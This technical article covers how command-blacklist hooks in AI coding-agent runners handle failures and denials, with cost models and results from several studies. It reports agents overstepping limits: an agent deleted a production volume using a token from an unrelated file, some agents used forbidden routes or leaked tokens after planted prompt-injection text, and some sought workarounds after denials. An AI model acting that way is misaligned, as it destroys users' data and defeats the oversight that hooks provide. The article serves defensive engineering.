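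The runner can detect a missing program, a crash or a timeout by itself. With most other faults, the hook is still running, so the runner can detect the problem only if the hook reports it.

### Failed checks that look like successful ones

A working hook that finds no match normally exits with code 0, the conventional sign of success, and prints nothing. A hook that can't read its snapshot hasn't checked the call, but if it catches the error and exits normally, the runner receives the same reply. A setting that makes failed hooks block calls won't help, because the runner can't detect the failure. In Claude Code, even a hook that prints an error message as plain text counts as successful if it exits with code 0.

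The Bash script in GitHub's tutorial handles two similar faults in opposite ways. The script reads JSON with a helper program, `jq`. If `jq` is missing, the script stops with an error at its first step, and Copilot CLI denies every tool call. If `jq` is installed but can't parse a shell command's arguments, the script exits normally and the command runs. A comment in the code describes this choice as "allow (and rely on logs)".

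A hook's author can avoid such surprises by making the hook exit with an error code whenever it can't complete its check. The runner's failure setting then applies to nearly every fault in the table.

Unknown tools need a separate decision, because most new tools are harmless and a blacklist is supposed to allow whatever it doesn't list. Cursor's documentation recommends denying MCP calls whose server name is missing or unexpected, even if the hook allows other calls it doesn't recognise. In effect, this adds a short allowlist of servers to the blacklist.

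The runner can also exclude a hook before any call arrives. Copilot CLI skips a hook whose filter isn't a valid regular expression, and it rejects the whole configuration file if the JSON is invalid. Codex skips a changed hook until the user approves it again. A failure setting has no effect in these cases, because the runner never tries to start the hook.

### The case for failing open

When a hook breaks, the agent's next call is usually harmless. Blocking every call stops all the agent's work, most of which has nothing to do with deletion. It may even prevent the repair, since an agent that can't run shell commands can't investigate why the hook won't start.

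cdot65 chose to fail open for the Prisma AIRS hooks. They let a prompt or response through if the configuration is missing or invalid, the service is unreachable or slow, the input isn't valid JSON, or the code hits an unexpected error. They also let it through while a *circuit breaker* is open, meaning that the hook has stopped contacting a service that keeps failing. The developer considers it unacceptable to block someone's work because of an infrastructure fault, and describes security scanning as "a guardrail, not a gate".

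Failing closed may also reduce protection in the long run, because people remove tools that stop their work. If a hook fails on 0.1% of calls, failing open leaves those calls unchecked. But if failing closed led one developer in ten to uninstall the hook, about 10% of calls would go unchecked.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the argument depends heavily on it. An organisation can also install the hook centrally so that developers can't remove it. And cdot65's reasoning applies less well to deletions than to the text that Prisma AIRS scans, because a deletion may be final within seconds, while a later check may still catch the effects of a bad prompt.

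### The case for failing closed

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic argument for failing closed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. They reasoned that a mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate requests, and someone soon complains. If the system instead allowed everything its rules didn't exclude, a mistake would tend to let through requests it should refuse, and normal use might never reveal the problem.

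If a mistyped path breaks a hook that fails closed, the agent's first command is blocked and the developer looks for the cause. If the hook fails open, the agent works normally, and the developer may believe for months that the hook is protecting the project. Failing open can also do more lasting harm, because the developer can run a blocked command later but may never recover deleted data.

One reply is that a blacklist already departs from fail-safe defaults, since it allows everything it doesn't list. A working hook would allow `git status`, so a broken hook that stops it is stricter than a working one. Someone who fully accepted Saltzer and Schroeder's principle would use an allowlist.

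That reply is fair about the default, but it doesn't address their point about noticing mistakes. A fail-open hook can address it only if its failures are about as noticeable as a halt in the work.

### What each choice costs

A simple model shows when failing open is cheaper. Given that the hook has failed, let *p* be the chance that the waiting call is destructive, *L* the loss if it runs, and *c* the cost of holding a harmless call. Failing open costs *pL* on average, and failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*c*. Failing open is therefore cheaper when:

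*pL* < (1 − *p*)*c*

The two choices cost the same when *L* = (1 − *p*)*c* / *p*. If holding a harmless call wastes five minutes, the break-even losses are:

| Chance that the call is destructive | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 833 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 45 minutes |

If one call in 10,000 is destructive, failing open loses less time than failing closed unless a destructive call sets work back by more than 833 hours, or about 21 forty-hour weeks. Redoing a few discarded edits takes far less time than that, but recovering from the loss of a production database and its backups could take more.

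The model assumes that holding a destructive call prevents the whole loss. If the agent repeats the call after the repair and the hook catches only three in four such calls, the break-even loss rises from 833 to about 1,111 hours.

Whether it is better to fail open or closed can depend on the kind of action. Suppose that a destructive call wastes 40 hours on average and that one call in 10,000 is destructive. Failing open then wastes an average of about 14 seconds per failure, compared with five minutes for failing closed. Now suppose that a simple filter picks out 100 of the 10,000 calls, such as those containing `rm`, including the destructive one. For those 100, failing open wastes an average of 24 minutes per failure and failing closed just under five. For the other 9,900, failing open wastes no time. Failing closed on the 100 and open on the rest therefore wastes the least time.

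The filter has to run outside the hook so that it still works when the hook fails. Claude Code and Cursor can both filter shell commands by their text before starting a hook, and both set the failure behaviour separately for each hook. A team can therefore register one hook that fails closed for likely deletions and another that fails open for everything else.

These averages assume that failures are isolated, but a missing program affects every call until someone fixes it. With a persistent fault, the time it takes someone to notice can matter more than whether the hook fails open or closed. Suppose an agent makes 300 calls a day and one in 10,000 is destructive. If a fail-open hook stays broken for a month of 20 working days, the agent makes 6,000 unchecked calls, of which an average of 0.6 are destructive. If failing closed would have revealed the fault on the first call and stopped work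 for an hour, the break-even loss is 1 ÷ 0.6 hours, or 100 minutes. If an alert gets the fail-open hook repaired within a day, the average falls to 0.03 destructive calls and the break-even loss rises to 33 hours.

The model also gives the wrong break-even loss if destructive calls are more likely to make the hook fail, as a long command containing a script might. Suppose the hook fails on 0.1% of harmless calls and 5% of destructive ones. If one call in 10,000 is destructive, about one in 200 of the calls on which the hook fails is destructive, and the break-even loss falls from 833 hours to 17. The value of *p* has to be the proportion of destructive calls among those on which the hook fails, which a team can't measure from its ordinary traffic.

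Averaging also treats a rare disaster as equivalent to many small delays. A company that couldn't survive losing its database has reason to fail closed on database deletion, even where failing open is better on average.

### What the runners do by default

Claude Code, Cursor and Mistral's Vibe fail open by default, and each has a setting that changes this for an individual hook. Cursor's `failClosed` blocks the action if the hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON. Cursor recommends it for security-critical hooks on MCP tools. Mistral says Vibe's `strict` turns failures into denials instead of warnings.

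In Claude Code, setting `onFailure` to `block` makes a failed hook block the action. This requires version 2.1.295 or later. Anthropic says the setting covers a hook that can't start, a timeout, invalid JSON, an HTTP error, and any exit code other than 0 or 2 (code 2 is a deliberate denial). It works for hooks that run a command or send an HTTP request, but a hook that calls an MCP tool still fails open. To test the setting, Anthropic suggests leaving the script missing and asking the agent to run a harmless command such as `ls`, which Claude Code should block.

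On Windows, Claude Code's default also depends on whether Git Bash, a shell that comes with Git for Windows, is installed. Without it, a failed command hook can block the call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. Installing Git for Windows can then make the same hook fail open. Setting `onFailure` explicitly prevents this change.

Codex's handling of failed hooks is less clearly documented. *Codex CLI Hooks* (2026), a guide on Vaughan's blog, lists failing open as a design principle of the hook engine. OpenAI's manual from May 2026 confirms this for one kind of fault. If a PreToolUse hook returns a field that Codex doesn't support, Codex marks the hook as failed, reports the error and continues the call. The manual's descriptions of PreToolUse and its settings include no option to fail closed. But Codex does fail closed if a hook for approval requests returns certain reserved fields.

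Copilot CLI denies the call if a command hook crashes or exits with an error code, but a timeout always lets the call continue, even if an administrator installed the hook. GitHub does this so that a slow or unreachable hook doesn't silently block work. A hook that contacts a server over HTTP also fails open if the server is unreachable or returns an error. *github copilot cli tips tricks part 4* (2026), a blog post from March, says that hook failures never block the agent. Either Copilot has changed since then or the post omits the exception for hooks that run before a tool call.

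| Runner | Crash or error code | Timeout | Invalid output | Default time limit | Switch to fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Call continues | Call continues | Call continues | 600 seconds | `onFailure: "block"` |
| Cursor | Call continues | Call continues | Call continues | Depends on the platform | `failClosed: true` |
| Mistral Vibe | Call continues | Call continues | Call continues | 60 seconds | `strict = true` |
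| Codex | Fails open, according to *Codex CLI Hooks* | Fails open, according to the same guide | Call continues after unsupported fields | 600 seconds | None listed |
| Copilot CLI, command hook | Call denied | Call continues | Call continues | 30 seconds | None for timeouts |

In Claude Code and Copilot CLI, a call that continues after the hook fails still has to pass the runner's normal permission rules, so a person may have to approve it. Copilot's cloud agent grants all permissions in advance, so the call runs without anyone approving it.

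With the default settings, Claude Code and Codex can wait ten minutes for a frozen hook. Claude Code then runs the call without the hook's protection.

When several runners share a script, a bug that crashes it would stop work in Copilot CLI and leave Cursor unprotected. A team that wants Copilot to fail open has to catch errors inside the script and exit normally. To fail closed on slow checks, the script can set its own deadline below Copilot's 30-second timeout and exit with an error code when time runs out.

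A hook can also have its own defaults. CC Safety Net's project description calls it "fail-closed by default". It blocks calls if the input is malformed, the configuration is invalid or a set of rules is broken, but it blocks commands it can't parse only in strict mode. *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* (2026), also on Vaughan's blog, attributes all these blocks to strict mode, contradicting the project's description. In either mode, CC Safety Net must start before it can block a call. If Node.js is missing from the machine, it can't start, so the runner's default applies.

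### Between open and closed

If the current snapshot is damaged, the hook can fall back on the last valid one. If neither is readable, it can still apply a few rules built into the program itself, for actions such as formatting a disk. In outline:

```text
choose_rules():
    if the current snapshot is valid:
        use it
    else if the previous snapshot is valid:
        use it, and record "old snapshot"
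    else:
        use the built-in rules, and record "no snapshot"
```

The hook can block an action only if its program starts. For the few worst actions, a team can also add the rule to the runner's own permission system, such as Codex's `forbidden` rules, which the runner enforces even when the hook is missing.

A hook that can't finish its check can also ask a person. This suits rare faults, because someone who knows the project can quickly approve `git status` and look harder at a deletion, but it works only if the runner supports it. Copilot CLI can show the question, while Copilot's cloud agent treats "ask" as "deny" because no user is there to answer. Cursor supports "ask" in its hooks for shell commands and MCP tools, but its general tool hook accepts the answer without enforcing it. Codex treats "ask" as an unsupported reply and continues the call, so the hook fails open.

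Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose setting the response by risk. In their design, an agent proposes an action, a separate checker scores it, and an enforcement layer decides whether to allow it. If the checker takes too long, the response depends on the action:

- For high-risk actions, which include irreversible operations and the use of privileged tools, the enforcement layer blocks the action and opens a priority case for review.
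- For lower-risk actions, it may let the action run, but it has to log the event and refer it for review.
- If timeouts persist, a circuit breaker puts the whole system into a restricted mode.

This fits the cost model well because it fails closed where *L* is large and treats a persistent fault differently from a single slow call. Unlike the restricted mode, the circuit breaker in the Prisma AIRS hooks lets everything through. A coding team might restrict an agent to reading files and running tests until the hook works again.

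The enforcement layer needs some way to judge an action's risk when the checker hasn't answered. In a coding runner, the filters would have to do this, and they look only at the tool's name or the text of the command. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated their architecture on a learned spatial model and a simulated patient portal. They report that small updates could correct the checker's decisions, but they give no measurements of how well the tiered timeouts work.

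### Recording unchecked calls

A developer can't tell from a lack of denials whether a fail-open hook is working. If one call in 10,000 is destructive and the agent makes 300 calls a day, a perfect hook would deny a call only about once every 33 days. For most of that time, a hook with a mistyped path would show the same lack of denials.

The runners give some warning when a hook fails. Anthropic advises developers to watch for Claude Code's error notice the first time a policy hook is due to run, because a hook with the wrong path will never run. Cursor lists hook errors in an output panel, and Copilot CLI shows a warning after a timeout. *Hook Gotchas* (2026), another post on Vaughan's blog, warns that a broken Codex hook "fails silently", although OpenAI's manual describes at least one fault that Codex reports.

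An on-screen notice is little use if the agent works overnight. Copilot's cloud agent also deletes the files that hooks write, including logs, when a job ends. GitHub recommends sending anything worth keeping to a server, but the cloud agent's firewall blocks most addresses until an administrator allows them.

The record should include the time, the machine, the tool, the type of failure, and the versions of the runner, hook and snapshot. It should also include the command, with passwords and tokens removed, so that someone can check what ran. The entry has to be easy to tell apart from an ordinary one. GitHub's sample script logs each call before trying to parse its arguments, so a call it can't parse still appears in the log, but the entry doesn't show that the script skipped its rules.

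A hook that never starts can't log that failure, so the evidence has to come from the runner or from comparing the runner's list of tool calls with the hook's list of verdicts. If a call that the hook should have covered has no verdict, it went unchecked. A team could run this comparison at the end of each session with a program that doesn't depend on the hook's files.

One timeout can wait for a weekly review, but a missing program should trigger an immediate alert, because the next call will probably go unchecked too. A prompt alert may help even after a destructive call has run, if the service delays deletions as Railway does.

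## Making a denial stop the action

When a tool call matches a rule, the runner still has to read and parse the hook's decision, then block the call. A hook can recognise a destructive command and log the denial, but the command can still run if the hook's reply is in the wrong format.

### From the hook's output to the model

Claude Code and Codex accept the same form of denial. For the hard reset, it could look like this:

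```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "A hard reset discards uncommitted edits. git stash keeps them."
  }
}
```

The hook prints this to standard output, the channel for a program's normal results, and exits with code 0. The code means only that the hook ran properly, not that it approves the command. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason, as in Anthropic's example.

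The hook can instead exit with code 2 and write its reason to standard error. Claude Code then gives the model this reason as the tool's error, preceded by the event name, the tool name and the command that started the hook. That command usually includes the path to the hook's script, which is another reason to keep the script where the agent can't edit it.

Cursor has its own JSON format, with one message for the developer and another for the agent:

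```json
{
  "permission": "deny",
  "user_message": "The guard blocked a hard reset.",
  "agent_message": "A hard reset discards uncommitted edits. git stash keeps them."
}
```

The table shows how the three runners treat different replies to their general pre-tool event, with default failure settings.

| Hook's reply | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 0 with a valid JSON denial | Blocks the call | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
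| Exit 2 | Blocks the call | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
| Exit 1 without JSON | Continues the call | Continues the call, according to *Codex CLI Hooks* | Continues the call |
| "Ask" | Asks a person | Reports a fault and continues the call | Accepts the reply but doesn't enforce it |
| `continue: false` | Stops the agent | Reports a fault and continues the call | Not listed for this event |

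### Replies that lose the denial

Programs that fail usually exit with code 1, so a hook's author who thinks of a denial as a failure may write `exit 1`. But a Python script that crashes also exits with 1, so the runner can't distinguish a refusal from a bug. Claude Code and Cursor treat the code as a bug and, because they fail open by default, let the call continue. Anthropic advises using code 2 in any hook that enforces a policy.

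A team that uses several runners could easily miss this mistake. Copilot CLI denies a call when the hook exits with an error code, so a script that used `exit 1` would pass a test there but fail to block the call in Claude Code.

Exit code 2 can also be ambiguous. The search program `grep`, for example, exits with 2 if it can't read a file, and a hook that passes on that code will block a harmless call. A JSON denial avoids this problem but has to be the only thing the hook prints. If the script prints a debugging message first, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and finds no decision in it. Setting `onFailure` to `block` doesn't help, because plain text doesn't count as a failure.

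Some scripts break the JSON by pasting the blocked command into the reason. If the command contains quotation marks, the reply may no longer be valid JSON, and the runner will treat the denial as a fault. Building the reply with a JSON library is safer because the library escapes the quotation marks.

The hook script itself can also lose a denial. A shell script normally exits with the code of its last command, so if it uploads statistics after the policy check, a successful upload replaces the check's exit code of 2 with 0. Anthropic's example avoids this by exiting as soon as the check returns an error code. A script can also start the check in the background and exit before it finishes. Claude Code stops reading output soon after the script exits, so a later denial has no effect.

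The hook must also issue the denial on the right event. In Claude Code, exit code 2 blocks a call on `PreToolUse`. On `PostToolUse` the tool has already run, and on `PermissionRequest` exit code 2 has no effect unless the hook also returns a decision.

### Gaps in Cursor's enforcement

As of September 2026, Cursor's general `preToolUse` hook doesn't enforce "ask", so the developer sees no question or error. Cursor treats "ask" as a denial in the hook that runs before a subagent starts.

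An adapter should turn "ask" into "deny" for Codex and for Cursor's general hook, because otherwise the calls that the policy reserves for a developer's judgement run without review. This change blocks some work that the developer would have approved, so the denial message should explain that they can run the command themselves.

On Cursor, the adapter can still return "ask" for shell commands and MCP tools by registering for the events specific to them. It still needs the general hook for Cursor's file-editing and deletion tools, where it has to return "deny" instead.

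Unless the hook has `failClosed` set, a missing bracket at the end of a denial also turns it into permission.

Cursor's cloud agents don't support hooks in a user's home folder, hooks that ask a language model for the verdict, or the special event for MCP tools. A guard for MCP tools that works on a developer's computer may therefore not run in the cloud. Cloud agents do support `preToolUse`, which covers MCP tools, so that event is the better choice there.

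A wrong path can cause the same problem on a developer's machine. Cursor runs project hooks from the project's main folder and user hooks from `~/.cursor/`. If a developer copies a hook from one configuration to the other without changing its relative path, Cursor won't find the script. Project hooks run only in a workspace the user has marked as trusted.

### When several hooks check one call

Hooks from a company, a plugin and a developer may all check the same call. Claude Code runs them in parallel and applies the strictest verdict, so one hook's approval can't override another's denial. From strictest to least strict, the verdicts are "deny", "defer" (which pauses a non-interactive run so that another program can supply an answer), "ask" and "allow". A hook that exits with code 2 blocks the call even if it also prints JSON allowing it.

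Codex also starts all matching hooks at the same time, and OpenAI notes that one hook can't prevent another from starting. If one hook makes a backup and another denies the call, the backup still happens. If any hook denies an approval request, the request is denied. A team can test whether the same rule applies before ordinary tool calls by installing one hook that allows a harmless command and another that denies it.

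Cursor ranks hooks by source, with enterprise settings first, then team, project and user settings. When hooks' replies conflict, the higher source takes precedence. Taken literally, this means an enterprise hook's "allow" could override a project hook's "deny". An organisation should therefore put its blacklist in the enterprise settings, and test what happens when hooks conflict before relying on a lower-level hook to block an action.

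All three runners also let a hook rewrite a call before it executes. If the hooks run in parallel, the guard may check the original command while another hook replaces it. Any hook that rewrites commands should therefore check its replacement against the same blacklist.

### Other calls in the same reply

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, and a runner may execute them in parallel. Denying one doesn't necessarily stop the others. If the hook holds one call for a person's approval, the others may finish before that person answers.

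*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured this problem in six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. It didn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action. Khan gave each of these five a small workflow with an approval request on one branch and an action on a parallel branch. In all five, the action ran while the workflow was waiting for approval, so a rejection came too late to stop it. Khan calls this a *sibling leak*.

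Another test used 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 parallel actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the request on its own branch.

A pre-tool hook is directly in the path of the call it checks, much like the approval request before those 363 actions, so the results don't suggest that a denied call will run anyway. The risk comes from related calls that the hook allowed. Suppose an agent asks in one reply to delete an old storage volume and email customers that their data has moved. The hook allows the email and asks a person about the deletion. If the person rejects the deletion because the move isn't complete, the email may already have gone out.

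Khan also ran live models in LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tended to produce this pattern. An action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model requested the calls together, the leak followed. The differences between models came entirely from how often they did so.

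These rates don't describe everyday work. On tasks from τ-bench, an independent customer-service benchmark, 71 replies contained a call that would need approval, and none combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o wrote 52 of those replies, and 9 of the 52 combined two or more data-changing calls. When Khan chose tasks that involved two separate consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, GPT-4o requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action that ran while someone was deciding whether to give approval.

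Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before it takes effect. It holds an action until a person decides, treats a rejection as final, releases each action only once and refuses further actions from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked, and the check took about 1 ms per write. SoundGate fails closed, so an action doesn't run if SoundGate is unreachable.

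Khan proved these properties for a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision logic, then compared the model with the real program over 12 million random operations and found no differences. The comparison is strong testing, but it doesn't prove that the program always matches the model.

The guarantee also assumes that every action goes through SoundGate. Khan used operating-system controls to enforce this for network traffic, but a coding agent can do serious damage by deleting local files, and enforcing it for those deletions requires separate controls on the file system. SoundGate can't undo an action it has already released.

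Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, proposes rules for the order in which a runner should handle calls:

- It should decide refusals before permissions.
- Only read-only calls may start before the model's reply is complete.
- After someone stops the agent, no new tool call or model request may start.
- Each call should have exactly one result, matched to it by an identifier.

The second rule prevents a runner from acting on an incomplete reply that it may later discard. The last rule helps the model after a partial denial. If a runner blocks one of three calls and reports only the denial, the model may repeat the two that succeeded.

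Joshi derived the rules from building a runner called Crewroom and testing ten others by hand. Crewroom met 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist and failed 14, including the one on refusals; the other five were untested. In one test, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out, but the command kept running and completed its action. The rules are therefore more useful as a list of things to test than as a description of what runners do.

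### What the denial message should contain

Besides a safer alternative, the message should tell the model what ran and what it can still do. For a line that contains a hard reset, an illustrative message could read:

> Rule git.reset-hard blocked this command line, and no part of it ran. A hard reset would discard uncommitted edits, but `git stash` keeps them. If the task requires a hard reset, the developer can run it. Work that doesn't depend on the reset can continue.

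Without the first sentence, the model might treat the harmless commands in a multi-command line as having run. The rule's name helps the developer find the source of a false block.

The denial message explains the danger without quoting the rule's pattern. If it described only the forbidden text, the model might rewrite the command until it no longer matched.

Denial messages are probably safer worded as statements of fact than as orders. Anthropic recommends factual wording for context that hooks add to a conversation, because text that resembles a system command can trigger Claude's defences against injected instructions. That advice isn't specifically about denials, but the model reads both.

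### What agents do after a refusal

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) studied how 12 coding agents coped with restrictions like those on company computers, using the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Under the strictest policy, the agents had limited network access, could write only to certain folders and had no administrator rights. The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents saw only ordinary errors.

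The next table covers the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the strictest policy.

| Outcome | Without restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Most of the additional failures came from agents that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, and few came from agents that gave up early. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked requests. Davidovich and colleagues studied two tasks more closely with one model and found that the median cost roughly tripled. They attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds, such as building software from source after the policy blocked the usual method.

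A workaround can be legitimate, but it becomes dangerous when the agent is looking for another way to carry out a deletion that the policy forbids. PocketOS's agent, for example, hit a credential mismatch and then used a token from an unrelated file. OpenAI warns that a Codex hook isn't "a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. The blacklist should therefore cover a destructive action in every tool that can perform it.

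The study doesn't show whether a clear denial message reduces this persistence, because its agents received no explanation. A team could test this by comparing sessions that use short messages with sessions that use detailed ones.

A hook can also count denials and stop the agent after, say, three attempts at the same forbidden action. In Claude Code, it can stop the agent by returning `continue: false`. The adapter must not send that field to Codex, which doesn't support it here.

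### An end-to-end test

The marker test described earlier shows which tools reach the hook. A tester can extend it to find out whether the runner obeys the verdict. In this version, the temporary rule denies any command containing `canary-4821`:

1. Ask the agent to create `control.txt` and then `canary-4821.txt` with separate shell commands. Check from a separate terminal that only the first file exists.
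2. Ask for two more files in one reply, one with the marker in its name and one without. Only the second should appear.
3. If the policy uses "ask", change the temporary rule to that verdict and request another marked file. Check that it is absent while the question is open and after rejecting the request.
4. After the session ends, check again for marked files, in case a command finished late.

The control file shows that the agent could have created the marked one. Even so, a missing file doesn't prove that the hook worked, because the model may have declined to make the call. The hook's log and the runner's list of tool calls help to explain the result:

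| Marked file | Hook's log | Runner's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Denial | Call denied | The denial worked |
| Present | Denial | Call ran | The runner couldn't read the verdict or didn't enforce it |
| Present | No entry | Call ran | The hook didn't run, or failed before logging |
| Absent | No entry | No call | The model didn't request the action, so the test is inconclusive |

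In Cursor, a second hook can record denials separately from the guard's own log. It runs on the `postToolUseFailure` event, which fires after a denied call and gives the failure type as `permission_denied`.

Davidovich and colleagues ran similar checks before every trial. They tested that each restriction blocked what it should and that permitted actions still worked. If a required check failed, they discarded the environment and started again. A team could do the same before leaving an agent to work overnight.

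The test has to be repeated after every runner update, because an update can change how the runner reads a verdict even if the hook stays the same. A start-up script can save the runner's version after each successful test and require a new test when the version changes.

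## What a blacklist hook prevents and what it misses

How much harm a working blacklist hook prevents depends on how often agents attempt destructive actions and how often the list covers those actions. The closest measurements come from two experiments that tempted coding agents to take harmful actions.

### Runners with their denylists on and off

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in security settings of six runners: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. It compared each mechanism on and off, with the other settings unchanged and the same model, GLM-5.2, in every runner. The denylists were the runners' own, such as Claude Code's option to disallow `rm` commands, so the study tests the idea behind a blacklist hook but not hooks themselves.

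The benchmark has 23 coding tasks, each with a legitimate user request. Zhu and colleagues planted hostile material where the agent would find it, such as in documentation or a tool description. In the two denylist tasks, this material described deleting a database table or copying a signing key as a necessary step before validation.

After each run, ordinary programs inspected the files, databases and recorded events. Some checks looked for the work the user had requested, and others for the effects the attacker wanted. The percentages in the table are shares of these checks, not of runs.

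| Mechanism | Runners compared | Attack effects, off → on | Requested work, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |

The table shows why some controls disrupt requested work more than others, but not that denylists are better than allowlists, because each mechanism was tested on its own tasks and attacks. Network isolation removed access that the tasks needed, and 161 of the 162 checks on requested work that were lost under it involved the network. A denylist blocks only a few actions. It even improved the requested work, partly because some reports no longer contained the copied key that had made them invalid.

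The protection depends on what is on the list. Codex CLI and gptme have denylists that users can't switch off, so Zhu and colleagues could test them only with the lists on. Attack effects appeared in 10% of the checks for Codex CLI and 40% for gptme. Three other runners with no denylist also had a rate of 40%. This suggests that gptme's list covered few of the harmful actions in these tasks.

A denylist blocks the same command whether a planted document suggested it or the agent thought of it, so the blocking should also work against accidents. The 41.7% rate doesn't apply to accidents, because it comes from tasks designed to provoke harmful actions. Accidents can also take forms that no list's author considered, whereas the researchers chose the harmful actions in these tasks in advance.

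Agents may also react differently to a denial outside these tasks. The harmful step in these tasks was unnecessary, so an agent could skip it and still finish. An agent that deletes something by mistake often believes the deletion will solve its problem, so it may look for another way to delete it.

### Written rules and an enforced gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared written rules with an enforced block. It tested four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked under three conditions: no rules file, a 278-word file of coding and security rules, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Permission prompts were off throughout.

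All the agents except Gemini CLI, whose prepaid credit ran out, also faced four temptations:

- A service refused a request, and the documentation described another route marked "do not use".
- The agent's credential didn't work, but the repository contained a more powerful token and described a destructive admin route.
- Planted text told the agent to post its token to a particular address.
- A file recommended an invented software package.

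The gate was a filter in front of a simulated service. It compared each web request with a fixed table of forbidden routes and returned an error if the request matched one. This is similar to a compiled blacklist, but the gate was at the service instead of the runner, so it checked every request to the service, whichever tool the agent used.

No destructive call succeeded under any condition. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. One of the five involved the destructive route. With the neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. In one run the agent used the forbidden route, in two it posted the token, and in one it added the invented package.

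The gate stopped every request listed in its table, including seven attempts in a single run, but it can't be credited with the absence of destruction. In three runs without the gate, OpenCode also called the destructive route, and the simulated service itself refused the requests. In 28 of the 45 runs with that temptation, the agent asked a person before doing anything destructive. Only 15 of the 45 runs had no gate, and Dhuri calculates that no successful destructive actions in 15 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 20%.

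A mistake in the script that launched the tests left the gate on in every run with no file or with the rules file, wherever the gate was available. The study therefore also can't show how many crossings the gate prevented, or whether the written rules reduced them.

With the rules file, Codex CLI's pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because the agent applied a rule about repeated requests to tasks that didn't require it. The other three agents' pass rates fell by less than 2.5 points.

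### What a tool call doesn't show

A hook can inspect only what is in the tool call, so it can miss harmful code that the call runs. If the agent runs a script, the call may contain only the script's name. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave an agent a tool called `validate_patch`, which checked a proposed code change and then silently deleted a system file. The call looked the same as a call to a tool that only checked the change. A script can also hide accidental harm from a hook, as happened in the reported cleanup of Windows junctions.

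The effect of a remote request depends on the service that receives it. In April, a request to Railway's API permanently destroyed a volume. Railway later extended its 48-hour delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), after which the same request could be undone. A hook's author has to learn about such changes from the provider.

A credential is usually a string of characters that doesn't show what it controls or why someone created it. Crane didn't know that his domain token could delete volumes, and a hook couldn't have determined this by reading the token. Agents do use credentials they find. In Dhuri's study, a token that OpenCode had found in the repository reached the service in 9 of the agent's 15 runs on the destructive boundary.

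A series of calls can also cause harm even if each one looks harmless. For example, an agent might move the only export of a database into a temporary folder, then clear that folder an hour later. A hook that judges each call separately can't connect the two actions. A rule that takes history into account, like those in FORGE, could if it had a record of both.

### Testing the PocketOS request against a blacklist

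PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with a shell command that sent a request to Railway's API. Crane published the command with the token removed. It contained the API's address, the operation name `volumeDelete`, and the volume's identifier.

| Rule | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive deletion of files | No | The command didn't touch local files |
| Dropping a database table | No | The request contained no database statement |
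| `railway volume delete` | No | The agent called the API instead of Railway's command-line tool |
| A request to Railway's API containing `volumeDelete` | Yes | Both appeared in the command |
| Deleting anything in production | Only after a lookup | The request identified the volume but not its environment |

The third rule in the table is based on a command in Railway's manual. An author who read only that manual might have thought this rule covered volume deletion. The API rule also depends on how the hook parses the command. Many parsers ignore quoted text because the local shell doesn't execute it, but here the quoted text was an instruction to Railway.

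Someone could have written the API rule before the incident. Another Railway customer had lost a volume eleven days before it, on 13 April 2026. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, and quoted the API documentation's warning about this. But whoever writes the rules needs a reason to read the documentation of every service the agent might reach, and PocketOS's agent was supposed to be doing routine work in staging.

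The hook needed only the operation's name to deny every volume deletion, but it also had to know which environment the volume belonged to if it was to allow deletions in staging and deny them in production. grith's *Destructive action* describes a filter that makes a similar distinction, denying destructive operations aimed at production that it would otherwise send for review. In this case the hook would have had to query Railway for the volume's environment, which takes time and requires its own credential.

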